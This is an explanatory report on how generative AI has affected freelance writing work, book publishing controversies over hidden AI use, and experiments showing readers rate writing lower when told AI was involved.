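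Some freelancers also leave. If 500 writers share 1,000 jobs, they average two each. If the number of jobs then falls 20%, to 800, and 80 writers quit, the remaining 420 average about 1.9 each, a drop of only 5%. Hui and colleagues included only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so their study misses the losses of anyone who had closed an account by then.

The number of posts is therefore a better measure of how much work disappeared, while the number of contracts better reflects what happened to writers who stayed. Neither count shows what the writers who left earned afterward.

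Freelancers competed harder for the jobs that remained. Among employers who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, automation-prone jobs attracted 8.6% more bids each, relative to the comparison group. The maximum budgets for these jobs also rose by 5.7%, and the published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* describes the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. Average budgets can rise without clients paying more for the same work. If a client stops posting $20 product descriptions but still posts $200 reports, the average budget rises even though no writer is paid more.

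### Short jobs and replaceable skills

Clients are more likely to replace a freelancer if they can judge and use the chatbot's output themselves. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, tested this with more than three million posts from January 2021 to September 2023. They sorted the posts into 116 groups of skills, then used an AI model and their own judgement to put each group into one of three classes:

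- Substitutable work is work that a non-expert could do about equally well with a chatbot. This covered 12 groups, mostly writing and translation.
- Complementary work still needs an expert, but a chatbot at least halves the time the expert takes. Much of the programming work fell into this class.
- Unaffected work is work where a chatbot saves even an expert less than half the time. The researchers included illustration and graphic design here, because the first version of ChatGPT produced only text.

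After ChatGPT's release, job posts for freelance work that it could do fell by about 25% relative to posts for unaffected work. The absolute fall was only 7%, and the rest of the gap was growth in demand that writers missed. The 25% estimate may be slightly too low, because the comparison group included illustrators, and image generators were reducing some clients' need for them.

The decline was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less, where posts also fell by about 25%. The estimated fall was 13% for jobs of three to nine weeks and 6% for the longest jobs, but both could be due to chance. Posts seeking writers for company "About Us" pages fell by 59%, and posts for property descriptions and similar writing fell by 52%. A client can check a page about their own company in minutes, whereas a longer project usually requires someone to keep track of what the client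 wants.

Demand for work that complements AI showed no clear change overall. Demand for people who build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but that does little for a copywriter who can't program. Job posts seeking novices in complementary skills fell by about 15%, so the freelancers who most need to move into this work may find it hardest to do so.

### Whether the best freelancers lost more

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) found no sign that good writers and designers were safer, and some evidence that people with higher past earnings lost more. In the first version of the paper, they estimated that designers and artists with above-median earnings lost an extra 7% of their jobs and 14% of their income. For writers, the extra losses were 1.2% and 2.9%, and the difference in income could easily be due to chance.

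Later summaries overstated this result. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025) quotes Hui as saying that each additional 1% of past earnings meant a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. Taken literally, this would mean that a freelancer who had earned twice as much as another would lose more than their entire income. The 1.7% probably corresponds to multiplying past earnings by about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

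Freelancers who rarely found work also had little to lose, which could explain part of the pattern even if clients cut back on everyone equally. Teutloff and colleagues found that job posts for substitutable work fell by about 26% where clients wanted a veteran and 17% where they would accept a novice. This gap is in the same direction but small compared with the uncertainty.

If top freelancers did lose more, a likely reason is that AI helped weaker ones catch up. Hui and colleagues suggest in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that clients may see less value in paying extra for a strong reputation when cheaper freelancers can produce similar work with AI. An established copywriter might lose clients even to competitors who don't disclose that they use it.

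### Writing's decline continued into 2026

Those studies all end in 2023, when the tools were new and much weaker. More recent data come from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint study by staff at OpenAI and Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing, such as blog posts and marketing copy, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Over the next year, writing lost a further share of the market:

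| Category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Content writing lost almost a third of its share in one year, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Illustration lost share more slowly, and graphic design barely changed.

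Chin and colleagues also compared these posts with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only about 1.3% of the posts, which is consistent with people now doing much of this writing themselves. But most of those conversations did not replace a paid job, since many people who ask ChatGPT for a short text would not have hired a writer.

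Of 63 categories of work, 43 either lost share and were relatively common in ChatGPT use, or gained share and were relatively rare in it. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern, so AI can't be the only thing changing what clients want.

The study counts posts rather than earnings, so a writer who moved into video editing might have lost no income. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and others, who found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, though specialised skills could make the move difficult. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly concludes that AI is replacing much routine freelance work while employers ask for more complex tasks. But there is no sign of a recovery for people who kept selling ordinary web and marketing copy.

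### What freelancers tell clients

Unlike a novelist's readers, a freelancer's client can simply ask about AI. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 other freelancers and 145 clients. They showed another 100 freelancers the AI rules these clients had written and asked what the rules allowed. The freelancers did many kinds of work, not only writing and design.

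About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. The 41 interviewees dealt with disclosure in five ways:

| What the freelancer does | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Tells clients only if they ask | 16 |
| Tells clients but stresses that AI only assisted | 9 |
| Decides case by case | 8 |
| Tells clients openly from the start | 5 |
| Never tells clients | 3 |

Most freelancers who didn't tell clients they used AI thought it was too ordinary to mention, and weren't afraid of how clients would react. One compared disclosing it to telling a boss which program you use for email. Others assumed that a client who offered a low fee and a tight deadline expected them to use AI.

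About 78% of clients said they would allow freelancers to use AI, while 14% discouraged it entirely. About 26% expected freelancers to tell them without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. Nearly two thirds of freelancers believed that clients could usually spot AI work, but clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of 5 on average. One freelancer took a client's silence as consent, though some silent clients presumably hadn't noticed the AI.

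Written rules did not make clear how freelancers could use AI. Upwork had no platform-wide guideline on AI use when Hwang and colleagues wrote the paper in 2025, although a user had asked on the company's forum in March 2023 what its position was. Many clients' policies relied on phrases such as "common sense" and "human judgment". Some policies headed "no AI" still allowed it for drafting or administrative tasks.

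Policies that allowed AI only for "minor tasks" caused particular confusion. Clients and freelancers both counted proofreading as minor, but many freelancers also counted early brainstorming, while clients considered coming up with ideas major. A copywriter who asks a chatbot for ten slogans and polishes one could break a client's rule without realising it.

Bans could also discourage honesty. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers to report any violation, but freelancers often reasoned that an admission would only prove their misconduct. They were more willing to disclose AI use to clients who encouraged it. So if disapproval faded, more freelancers would probably disclose their AI use, even without new rules.

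A client who objects to AI can end the contract or demand a refund after the freelancer has done the work. The freelancers interviewed doubted that the platform would take their side in a dispute. But none described a direct conflict over AI, and several thought the extra work they could finish was worth the small risk. Hwang and colleagues did not ask what clients would pay once they knew about the AI use, and a client with no objection to AI might still want a discount.

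### How known time savings lower prices

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) describes how such discounts can arise. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them young students, between May and August 2025. Eleven worked in design and media, and nine in marketing and writing. Of the 30, 21 used AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, with 13 in both groups.

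Most of those who saw AI replacing work thought it mainly threatened someone else, such as beginners or people in another field. They expected using AI and updating their skills to protect them. Hasan argues that they face an "adoption bind": this protection may not last, because competitors and clients have the same tools and rates fall when everyone works faster.

One participant, a designer who had moved into academic writing, said that freelancers he knew used to refuse to design a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now doing it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template services such as Canva. Another participant, who worked in marketing, said that clients who offered her less told her they could do the job with AI too. The belief that AI has made the job easy is enough to lower a client's offer, even if the client is wrong about what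 AI can do and doesn't know whether she used it.

A made-up example shows what a freelancer stands to lose. Suppose a copywriter charges $200 for a set of web pages that takes ten hours, and AI cuts the time to three:

| | No AI | AI, client unaware | AI, client pays for three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $200 | $200 | $60 |
| Hours worked | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Earnings per hour | $20 | $67 | $20 |

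A copywriter who uses AI to finish a $200 job in three hours instead of ten keeps the full fee as long as the client doesn't know. Once the client knows and offers $60 for the three hours, the copywriter earns $20 an hour, the same as before AI. Making $200 then takes more than three such jobs, and clients are posting fewer of them.

Who benefits when AI saves time also depends on how the client pays. A copywriter who bills by the hour and records time honestly passes the saving on to the client at once, and one who bills ten hours for three hours' work is cheating. A copywriter can legitimately keep an undisclosed saving only under a fixed fee, and only if the client hasn't banned AI. Fixed fees are common, accounting for around 80% of the job posts that Demirci and colleagues considered.

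A client who knows how long the job takes can push the fee down toward $60 only if other freelancers who use AI are willing to work for about that much. The client could instead do the work with a chatbot, but if that would take four hours, and the client values that time at $40 an hour, it is still worth paying the copywriter up to $160.

Competition can also reduce the profit even if everyone keeps their AI use secret. A rival who needs only three hours can bid $120 without explaining how, and the copywriter then has to cut the fee or lose the job. Secrecy therefore protects the $200 fee only until enough competitors use AI to undercut one another.

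### How strong the evidence on prices is

There is little direct evidence that fees follow working time in this way. Only three of Hasan's participants described pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their fees. Hasan presents the adoption bind as a proposition to test. Logo prices could also have fallen without AI, since Canva and new freelancers would have pushed them down.

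A fall from ten hours to three is also larger than the average saving in the best-known experiment on professional writing. Noy and Zhang, whom Hasan cites, found that ChatGPT cut the time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. At that rate, the ten-hour job would take six hours, and a fee based on time would fall to $120. A client who noticed the better quality might agree to pay more.

Chin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether open AI use pays well, from jobs where clients asked for AI skills or tools, or wanted someone to improve AI output. Fixed budgets for these jobs were about 52% higher than for other jobs in the same category and month, probably because the projects were bigger. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, and freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work put in about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

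One would expect this if clients pay for time and keep most of the benefit of faster work. It isn't proof, because the AI-related jobs include a lot of technical work and the comparison doesn't follow the price of any one task. A proper test would track what clients pay for the same kind of logo or article over several years, as Hasan suggests.

Lower fees for simple work could also make it harder to become a skilled freelancer. Beginners often learn on banners, short articles and basic logos, which are the jobs clients can now most easily do themselves. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that falling demand pushes freelancers to rely on AI to survive, which leaves them less room for deep learning and further devalues their skills. That seems plausible for beginners, but nobody has yet measured how much income they lose as a result.

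### What freelancers gain and lose by being open

A freelancer who tells a client about using AI might be paid less, either because the client disapproves of AI or because the client realises the job took less time. Price cuts for the second reason would remain even if the stigma disappeared, and could become more common as freelancers talked more freely about how they work.

Suppose the copywriter secretly uses AI on 100 of the $200 jobs, and 14 of the clients oppose AI, in line with the 14% in Hwang and colleagues' survey. If half of those 14 find out and refuse to pay, the copywriter loses $1,400 out of $20,000. Without the stigma, the copywriter would keep that $1,400. But if clients who knew about the AI cut the average fee by more than 7%, to below $186, the copywriter would earn less than before. At $60 a job, the same 100 jobs would bring in only $6,000.

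The gain from openness would be larger if each discovery also led to a bad review or the loss of a regular client. The copywriter could also fill the 700 spare hours with similar $60 jobs, which would bring income back to $20,000 but require about 333 jobs in total instead of 100.

The end of the stigma would probably change less here than in markets where most buyers object, because clients who already allow AI have no objection to drop. It also wouldn't bring back the clients who now write their own web pages. An illustrator whose particular style the client wants could probably keep more of the benefit of working faster, by quoting a price for the finished picture and refusing to discuss hours. A copywriter who sells product descriptions has much less room to refuse, because the client can get the same thing from a rival or a chatbot.

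## Book publishing: hidden use, exposure and sanctions

An author who uses AI, or is merely suspected of it, can lose a publisher, an agent and many readers at once, whereas a freelancer who upsets a client by using it usually loses one job. The risk depends largely on how the author publishes. In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, the publishing journalist Friedman (2026) reports that self-published novelists who keep quiet about using AI seldom face any sanction, while Penguin Random House openly uses AI detection software.

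### Coral Hart's 21 pen names

Before AI, Coral Hart wrote up to a dozen romance novels a year under five pen names, according to Newser's *With AI, Romance Novelist's Books Are Done in 45 Minutes* (2026). In 2025 she used AI to produce more than 200 under 21 pen names. She told the New York Times that they sold about 50,000 copies and earned her six figures. Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* adds that she hides her use of AI from readers because of what she calls a strong stigma. She also fears for the publishing and coaching work she does under her real name.

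Hart's books sold about 250 copies each on average. If "six figures" means just over $100,000, each earned about $500, which would be a poor return on six months' writing. But she released about 17 times as many books as before, so her yearly income would have risen by about two thirds even if each book earned 90% less than her earlier novels.

By November 2026 Hart had written 370 novels with AI and put her earnings in the "high six figures", according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. She argues that churning out bad books would make no business sense, because Kindle Unlimited pays only for the pages people read. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* says that most Coral Hart books on the review site Goodreads have only one or two stars. But Coral Hart is a retired pen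 name that she has publicly linked to AI, so some of those ratings may express disapproval of AI.

All the sales and income figures come from Hart, who has a reason to make AI writing sound lucrative. She says she has taught more than 1,600 people to write novels with AI, and she is launching a writing program that costs $80 to $250 a month. Her students are also potential competitors. One of her courses promises a catalogue of three books, and if all 1,600 students managed that, they would add 4,800 novels to the market.

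Amazon's limit of two new titles per format a week allows 104 new e-books a year, about half of what she released in 2025. If the limit counts all of an author's pen names together, she could not publish at that pace now.

Hart reportedly planned to use some pen names for openly AI-assisted books. Their sales could indicate how much income authors lose by disclosing AI use, but no figures seem to be public. In November 2026 she was still advising authors not to disclose AI use unless the law required it, saying that authors who disclose it get death threats and are ousted.

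### Future Fiction Press

Future Fiction Press publishes only AI-generated novels and says so on the novels' Amazon pages. Its co-founder, Elizabeth Ann West, told the New York Times that a book "sells just fine" if its author hides the use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. Her comment implies that labelled books sell worse, though she gave no figures.

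West also teaches AI writing and expects readers to accept it eventually. Her remark about labels is more credible than that forecast because it makes her own labelled books sound less promising. But her labelled novels may differ from hidden ones in quality, price or advertising, so sales figures alone couldn't show how much the label reduces demand. Experiments that give people the same text with and without a label can better isolate readers' bias.

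### What authors say in surveys

Three surveys from 2025 asked different groups of authors about AI. BookBub's *How Authors Are Thinking About AI* covers mostly self-published authors. For *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) and the agency Gotham Ghostwriters surveyed 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* covers 258 novelists, 90% of them traditionally published.

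| Survey | Novelists or authors | Share using AI | Disclosure and disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookBub | 1,229 | 45% | 74% of users don't tell readers; 84% of non-users consider AI unethical |
| Bernoff | 291 | 42% | All non-users want labels on AI-generated work |
| University of Cambridge | 258 | 33% | 97% are extremely negative about AI writing whole novels |

None of these surveys used a random sample of authors. BookBub surveyed authors who use its marketing services, a group that Dan Holloway of the Alliance of Independent Authors calls the entrepreneurial end of the profession. Bernoff recruited respondents through sponsors' networks, including those of ghostwriters and marketers. People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to respond. A second edition of Bernoff's survey is under way, with results due in early 2027, according to Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI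 and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026).

In BookBub's sample, about a third of all authors used AI without telling readers, but many of them had no AI-written prose to disclose. Research was the most common use, and one author saw nothing to disclose because AI helped only with research, schedules and social media posts. The UK novelists also used AI mainly for tasks such as looking up facts, and only about 8% used it to edit their own text.

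In Bernoff's survey, 11% of fiction authors who use AI publish its text without significant editing, or about 5% of all fiction authors surveyed. Yet Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in 20% of the genre novels they sampled on Amazon. Both figures can be right, because a prolific author is only one respondent in a survey but may have many books in a sample. AI text can also remain detectable after heavy editing. But some respondents probably understated their AI use, and the people who publish the most AI books may not have taken the survey.

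Support for AI labels is weakest among the writers who would have to label their work. In Bernoff's survey of professional writers, 91% of non-users wanted labels on anything written with the aid of AI, compared with 25% of the most advanced users. More of both groups wanted labels on AI-generated work (97% and 55%). Some advanced users presumably fear lost sales, while others may see AI as an ordinary tool.

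Those advanced users had a median income of $120,100, 64% more than non-users. They more often worked in content marketing, while copy editors rarely used AI, so the gap doesn't show that AI raised their pay. Among the UK novelists, 39% said AI had already reduced their income, partly by replacing the copywriting and translation work that many rely on between books.

### *Shy Girl* and the *Granta* story

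Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It had good early reviews and thousands of Goodreads ratings before many readers began to suspect the use of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette released it in the UK that autumn and planned an American edition for spring 2026 through its imprint Orbit. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) describes months of complaints about the book's prose and lack of depth.

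In March 2026 the New York Times gave Hachette evidence that Ballard had relied heavily on AI. A day later, Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl* and said it would discontinue the British one, according to *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (Newser, 2026). Hachette said that Orbit had decided before the newspaper's article appeared, according to *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026), and a spokeswoman described a "lengthy investigation in recent weeks" (Mind Matters, 2026). Even if that is true, Hachette took public action only when a major newspaper was about to report the story, so fear of bad publicity probably influenced at least the timing.

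Ballard denied using AI and blamed an editor she had hired for the self-published version. She then withdrew from public life, and Hachette has made no definitive statement about who or what wrote the book, according to the University of Liverpool. If her account is true, an author can lose a contract because someone else used AI. Self-published authors who hire help realistically face this risk, because few of the freelancers surveyed by Hwang and colleagues would tell a client they had used AI unless asked.

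According to Harvard's *Do you have a guilty AI secret?*, the British literary magazine *Granta* responded in May 2026 to allegations that Jamir Nazir's prize-winning story "The Serpent in the Grove" was AI-generated, and Nazir has denied using AI to write it.

Steven Rosenbaum, by contrast, admitted using ChatGPT and Claude for his nonfiction book *The Future of Truth* after readers found that some quotations and sources seemed to be made up. He took responsibility and promised to correct future editions, according to Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing’s AI panic is here* (2026). Invented quotations make a nonfiction book worse whether or not AI produced them, so his critics would still have a complaint even if nobody minded the use of AI.

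### A lost $2 million deal

The largest known loss is an offer of more than $2 million for the American rights to Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Fourteen publishers bid, and an imprint of Macmillan won. The deal collapsed in July 2026, before publication, after Falade's agents withdrew their support over AI concerns, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026). Falade says he used AI only for research and that the cancellation was racially motivated.

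Publishers had valued the novel at over $2 million when they believed a person had written it, and the text was no worse after the agents raised their doubts. But disapproval may not explain the whole loss. Copyright may not protect the parts of a novel that AI wrote, so a film studio might hesitate to buy the rights even after the stigma had gone.

Friedman told Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that publishers and agents are trying to work out how much AI assistance would make a book likely to lose money. If that is their main concern, they will probably become more tolerant as readers do. Big publishers already use AI in their own operations. Prominent authors demanded that they promise never to release machine-made books, but the publishers did not make that promise.

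Hart can abandon a pen name that attracts suspicion and keep selling under 20 others, so she stands to lose much less than a novelist with one name and a large advance, who could lose years of income.

### The cost to authors who didn't use AI

In November 2026 Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent after a British publisher ran her novel *Wild Horse Country* through the AI detector Pangram. She denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. The 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans she had presented did not remove the suspicion.

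*Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) argues that drafts and notes are weak evidence that a writer worked without AI. A writer can give a chatbot old drafts and notes and ask it to repair the plot or finish the book, so someone with genuine drafts may still have relied heavily on AI. Drafts can also count against an author. The Canadian publisher of Thélyson Orélien, whose novel was on the longlist for France's Prix Goncourt, dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions.

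Friedman considers Pangram useful for whole manuscripts because it shows which passages look AI-written, and its makers say it is more likely to miss AI text than to flag human writing. But even rare errors add up when publishers check many books. If they ran 50,000 human-written manuscripts through a detector that wrongly flagged one in 2,500, the rate reported for Pangram on individual texts, they would suspect 20 innocent authors. The real number could be higher or lower, depending on how many flagged passages an editor would tolerate.

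The average author would lose very little from errors this rare, but those 20 could lose an advance, an agent and the chance of another deal. They would also struggle to get compensation. Friedman notes that nobody seems to have sued over these cases, and that a lawsuit would bring high costs and a painful search through private files.

Even without a detector, readers accuse authors of using AI when the prose sounds formulaic to them. Some UK novelists in the Cambridge study worried that such suspicion could damage their reputations. The end of the stigma would remove this risk for authors who never use AI, though they would also face more competition.

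### Contracts, certificates and the EU's AI Act

Publishing contracts commonly require authors to guarantee that the work is their own. According to thehuman2ai's summary of Authors Guild guidance, authors who submit AI text without saying so may be in breach, depending on the contract's wording. A breach could give the publisher grounds to cancel the book and reclaim the advance.

Contracts also limit what publishers may do. Many now include clauses meant to keep a book out of AI training data, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Authors Guild has published model clauses on AI. Bernoff recommends them in *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts* as protection against publishers that claim control over every digital use of a book. One reader of Kill Zone Blog (2026) doubted that individual authors have the leverage to insist on such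 terms.

Publishers allow themselves more freedom to use AI than they allow authors. In *AI Technology And HBG* (2025), Hachette Book Group distinguishes "operational" from "creative" uses of AI and supports the operational ones, but concedes that the line is hard to draw. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, authors have complained that large publishers push AI tools on them, which has sometimes led to invented quotations.

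Authors' organisations also have trouble agreeing on rules. In October 2026 the UK's Society of Authors left a charter on ethical AI use less than two weeks after helping to launch it, because members objected that it had not consulted them, according to Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026).

The Authors Guild wants compulsory labels for AI-generated books. In the meantime, it offers a "Human Authored" certificate for books that people wrote with no more than minor help, such as spell-checking. An author registers the book, signs a statement and may then display the mark. The certificate relies on the author's word, though a false claim would break the Guild's licensing agreement. Bluemoose Books, a small British publisher, plans its own AI-free stamp for its covers.

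The European Union's AI Act probably doesn't require labels on novels. Its disclosure duty for AI text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and romance novels aren't published for that purpose. The duty also exempts text that a person has reviewed if someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a nonfiction book such as Rosenbaum's would probably be exempt too. The Act also requires AI companies to make their systems' output detectable by machines, but this doesn't require novelists to tell readers anything.

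### Should authors have to tell readers?

In a Book Insights survey, 85% of US book buyers said a book should disclose whether AI helped write it, according to RA for All's *Understanding How Our Readers Feel About AI* (2026). Younger and older buyers differed in their comfort with AI but not in their demand for disclosure. Many were willing to accept AI as long as authors disclosed it.

Supporters of disclosure can argue that readers are misled if they buy a novel believing a person wrote it and wouldn't have bought it otherwise. Their reasons may be moral, such as an objection to training AI on authors' books without permission, which good prose wouldn't resolve. Disclosure also lets readers choose for themselves, including those who like AI books.

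Opponents of labelling can reply that it punishes honest people. According to the title of Cawley (2026), half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI without disclosing it, although they think other people should disclose it. Suppose a novelist expects to earn $10,000 from a book and a label would cut that by 30%, to $7,000. If staying silent carries a 10% chance of being exposed and losing everything, it is worth $9,000 on average. A novelist who cared only about money would choose the label only if the chance of exposure were above 30%.

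Readers also learn little from voluntary labels about the books that don't have them. If 40 of 100 novels contain AI text and ten of those are labelled, so do a third of the 90 unlabelled novels. Compulsory labelling would work better only if someone enforced it, and enforcement would lead to more use of detectors and more false accusations.

A single label can also mislead. Harvard notes that "AI-assisted" could mean a quick search for sources or something close to a rewrite. Authors who used AI only for research might lose as many sales as those who generated every chapter. Requiring the label only for AI-written prose would be fairer to authors who used AI for research, but editors would still have to decide how much AI polishing makes a text AI-written.

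As the stigma fades, authors will be penalized less for disclosing AI use, but also less for being caught hiding it, so disclosure won't necessarily become more common. However, readers may keep punishing authors who lie about using AI even after they stop minding the use itself. Disclosure would then become the safer choice, and authors who had built a following on false claims of human authorship would have the most to lose.

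## Experiments on how readers judge writing they know involved AI

Researchers separate the effect of an AI label from the quality of the writing by giving all readers the same text and changing only the description of its author.

### Sixteen attempts to remove the penalty

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of such experiments, 16 in all, run between March 2023 and June 2024 with a total of 27,491 participants. In the first, 1,342 American adults each read one of six poems that ChatGPT had written about impermanence, regret or memory. Each participant was told at random that the author was either ChatGPT or "a poet". Participants then rated the poem's quality and creativity, and how much they enjoyed it, on scales from 1 to 7.

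Part of the gap in that experiment could reflect respect for poets. But in several later experiments the supposed human author was only "a participant in a prior study", and the penalty still appeared, though more clearly in some than in others. In one of these, with 2,755 people, only enjoyment clearly fell.

Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2% across all the experiments, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise average 5 out of 7 would average about 4.7.

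Raj and colleagues spent most of the project looking for conditions that would shrink the penalty:

| What they varied or measured | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The text: narrator, poetry or prose, emotional tone, human or non-human characters | 5 | No consistent reduction |
| The instructions: judge the text as art, or for coherence and logic | 1 | No reduction |
| The image of the AI: articles about its abilities, or a name and gender for it | 5 | No reliable reduction |
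| Whether readers had mixed feelings | 2 | Readers became more negative, not more ambivalent |
| The human role: a person used AI as a tool | 3 | No reduction |

There were occasional exceptions. In one experiment, readers penalised a story about aliens less for involving AI than a similar story about people, at least when judging creativity and enjoyment.

The last row of the table matters most to a novelist who uses AI for part of the work. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), readers told that a person had used AI as a tool judged the text as harshly as if AI had written it alone. This supports the worry that a general "AI-assisted" label would hurt light users of AI as much as heavy ones. A more exact label, such as "AI helped with research only", might do less harm, but these experiments don't seem to have tested one.

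Some of the texts in those three experiments were award-winning short stories by human authors. Haoran Chu and a colleague likewise found that readers gave poor ratings to stories they believed were AI-written, even if a person had written them (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024). An author whom readers wrongly suspect of using AI can therefore expect a similar drop in ratings to one who did use it.

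### Authenticity as an explanation

Raj and colleagues also asked participants how authentic, human and meaningful a text seemed, and how much effort they thought had gone into it. They then used a mediation analysis to test whether these judgments could account for the AI statement's effect on enjoyment. For example, if the statement makes no difference to enjoyment among readers who found a text equally authentic, it may lower enjoyment mainly by making the text seem less authentic.

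Authenticity was the strongest explanation for the penalty across the experiments, according to Dolan. But effort explained it at least as well in some of them. In an experiment with short stories by GPT-4, the penalty disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences in authenticity. When the researchers allowed for differences in perceived effort, readers gave higher ratings to the stories they thought were AI-written.

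The experiments show convincingly that the AI statement lowers ratings, but they are weaker evidence about why. Participants rated authenticity, effort and enjoyment for the same text at about the same time. Someone who dislikes AI might mark a story down on all three, and the scores would move together even if none of them caused the others.

### Blind and labelled ratings

A blind rating, in which readers are told nothing about the author, measures how much they like the text itself. If the text is labelled with its origin, the rating also reflects how readers feel about that origin, so AI writing can do well in blind ratings and badly in labelled ones.

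In the published version of *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. Another 905 people only guessed which stories were which. The study was widely reported in 2026, and some accounts wrongly said that more than 2,500 people preferred ChatGPT's stories until they learned who had written them. Nobody in the study changed their mind after a reveal.

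ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026). Stories also scored higher if readers believed a person had written them, whoever the real author was. The two effects partly cancel out when readers are told who really wrote each story.

The following made-up scores combine the 6% advantage in quality with the 6.2% penalty that Raj and colleagues found:

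| | Reader believes a person wrote it | Reader believes AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written story | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| ChatGPT story | 5.3 | 5.0 |

With honest labels, the two stories tie at 5.0. If the AI use is concealed and readers assume a person wrote both, ChatGPT's story scores 5.3 and the other 5.0. If the stigma disappeared, ChatGPT's story would also score 5.3 with an honest label. A novelist who already hides AI use would therefore still score 5.3, but openly AI-written rivals would rise from 5.0 to 5.3.

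The 6% advantage is much less certain than the penalty, because it comes from only three stories on each side. Appel, Malecki and colleagues had 380 people each read one of 200 stories, half by ChatGPT and half by students. Readers found both kinds equally novel and entertaining, but felt less absorbed in the world of ChatGPT's stories. But the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes an experiment in which many ordinary readers preferred AI writing. Experts often preferred it too once the AI had learned from real authors' books.

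Labels can cancel an advantage that AI writing has when readers don't know its origin. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* compared personal stories by other people with stories that ChatGPT wrote to match the reader's own experience. Without labels, average empathy scores were 4.30 for ChatGPT's stories and 3.96 for the human ones. With labels, the scores were 4.02 and 3.93, too close to distinguish. ChatGPT stories from a ready-made collection scored lower than human ones even without labels, and labels widened the gap from 0.18 to 0.49 points.

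Most readers can't tell from the text whether AI wrote it. When the 905 people in Sears and Weisberg's study saw a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme, they identified the human one about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Experience with AI helped, but familiarity with fiction didn't. Writers who conceal their use of AI can therefore avoid the penalty with most readers, at least in a short story, though heavy users of AI may be harder to fool.

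### The author's race, gender and fame

Disclosure rules would be especially unfair if readers punished some authors more than others for disclosing the same use of AI. *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,970 people and one human-written health news article. The article appeared with a photograph and biography of an author, whose race (Asian, Black or white) and gender (man, woman or non-binary) varied between versions. Half of the 18 versions also carried a note that AI tools had assisted with the article. Participants rated its trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and how likely they were to share it.

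The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a 7-point scale. A 6.2% penalty would lower a rating of 5 by about twice as much, 0.31 points. Readers may care less about who writes the news than about who writes fiction. The note was also easy to miss, and about a fifth of participants couldn't correctly say afterwards whether they had seen one.

The penalty did not differ significantly by the writer's race or gender, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Only about 650 readers judged writers of each race, and half of those readers saw the note, so the experiment could have missed a penalty twice as large for one group as for another.

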